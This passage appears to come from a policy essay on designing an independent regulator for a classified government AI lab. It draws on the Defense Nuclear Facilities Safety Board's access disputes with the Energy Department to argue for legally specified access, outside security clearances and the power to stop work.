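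A regulator can keep its legal separation, protected budget and fixed terms when the work it oversees is classified, because a government can publish an organisation chart, a budget total and the length of a term while keeping the work secret. The regulator can still report to legislative committees in private, but their members cannot then tell voters what worries them. Classification rules out public hearings, press coverage and most lawsuits.

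Access is the weak point, because an owner that decides who may see secret work can shut out the regulator's staff. Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access* reports that a dispute over the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to Department of Energy staff and records has returned, four years after it was apparently settled. For a secret AI lab, the law should specify what the regulator may see, and an agency other than the owner should grant the security clearances.

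The law would also have to cover defence work explicitly. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) explains that the NRC licenses commercial reactors, while the energy and defence departments can authorise reactors for government purposes. If AI law had a similar exemption, a national lab might avoid regulation by classifying its work as defence.

Congress gave the safety board no power to give orders, partly because the Energy Department argued that publicity would be enough. The department said no secretary could ignore advice that the public had read. Senator John Glenn, whose bill led to the board, doubted this because much of what the board and the department discussed would be classified. The regulator of a secret AI lab could rely on publicity even less, so it would need the power to stop the work.
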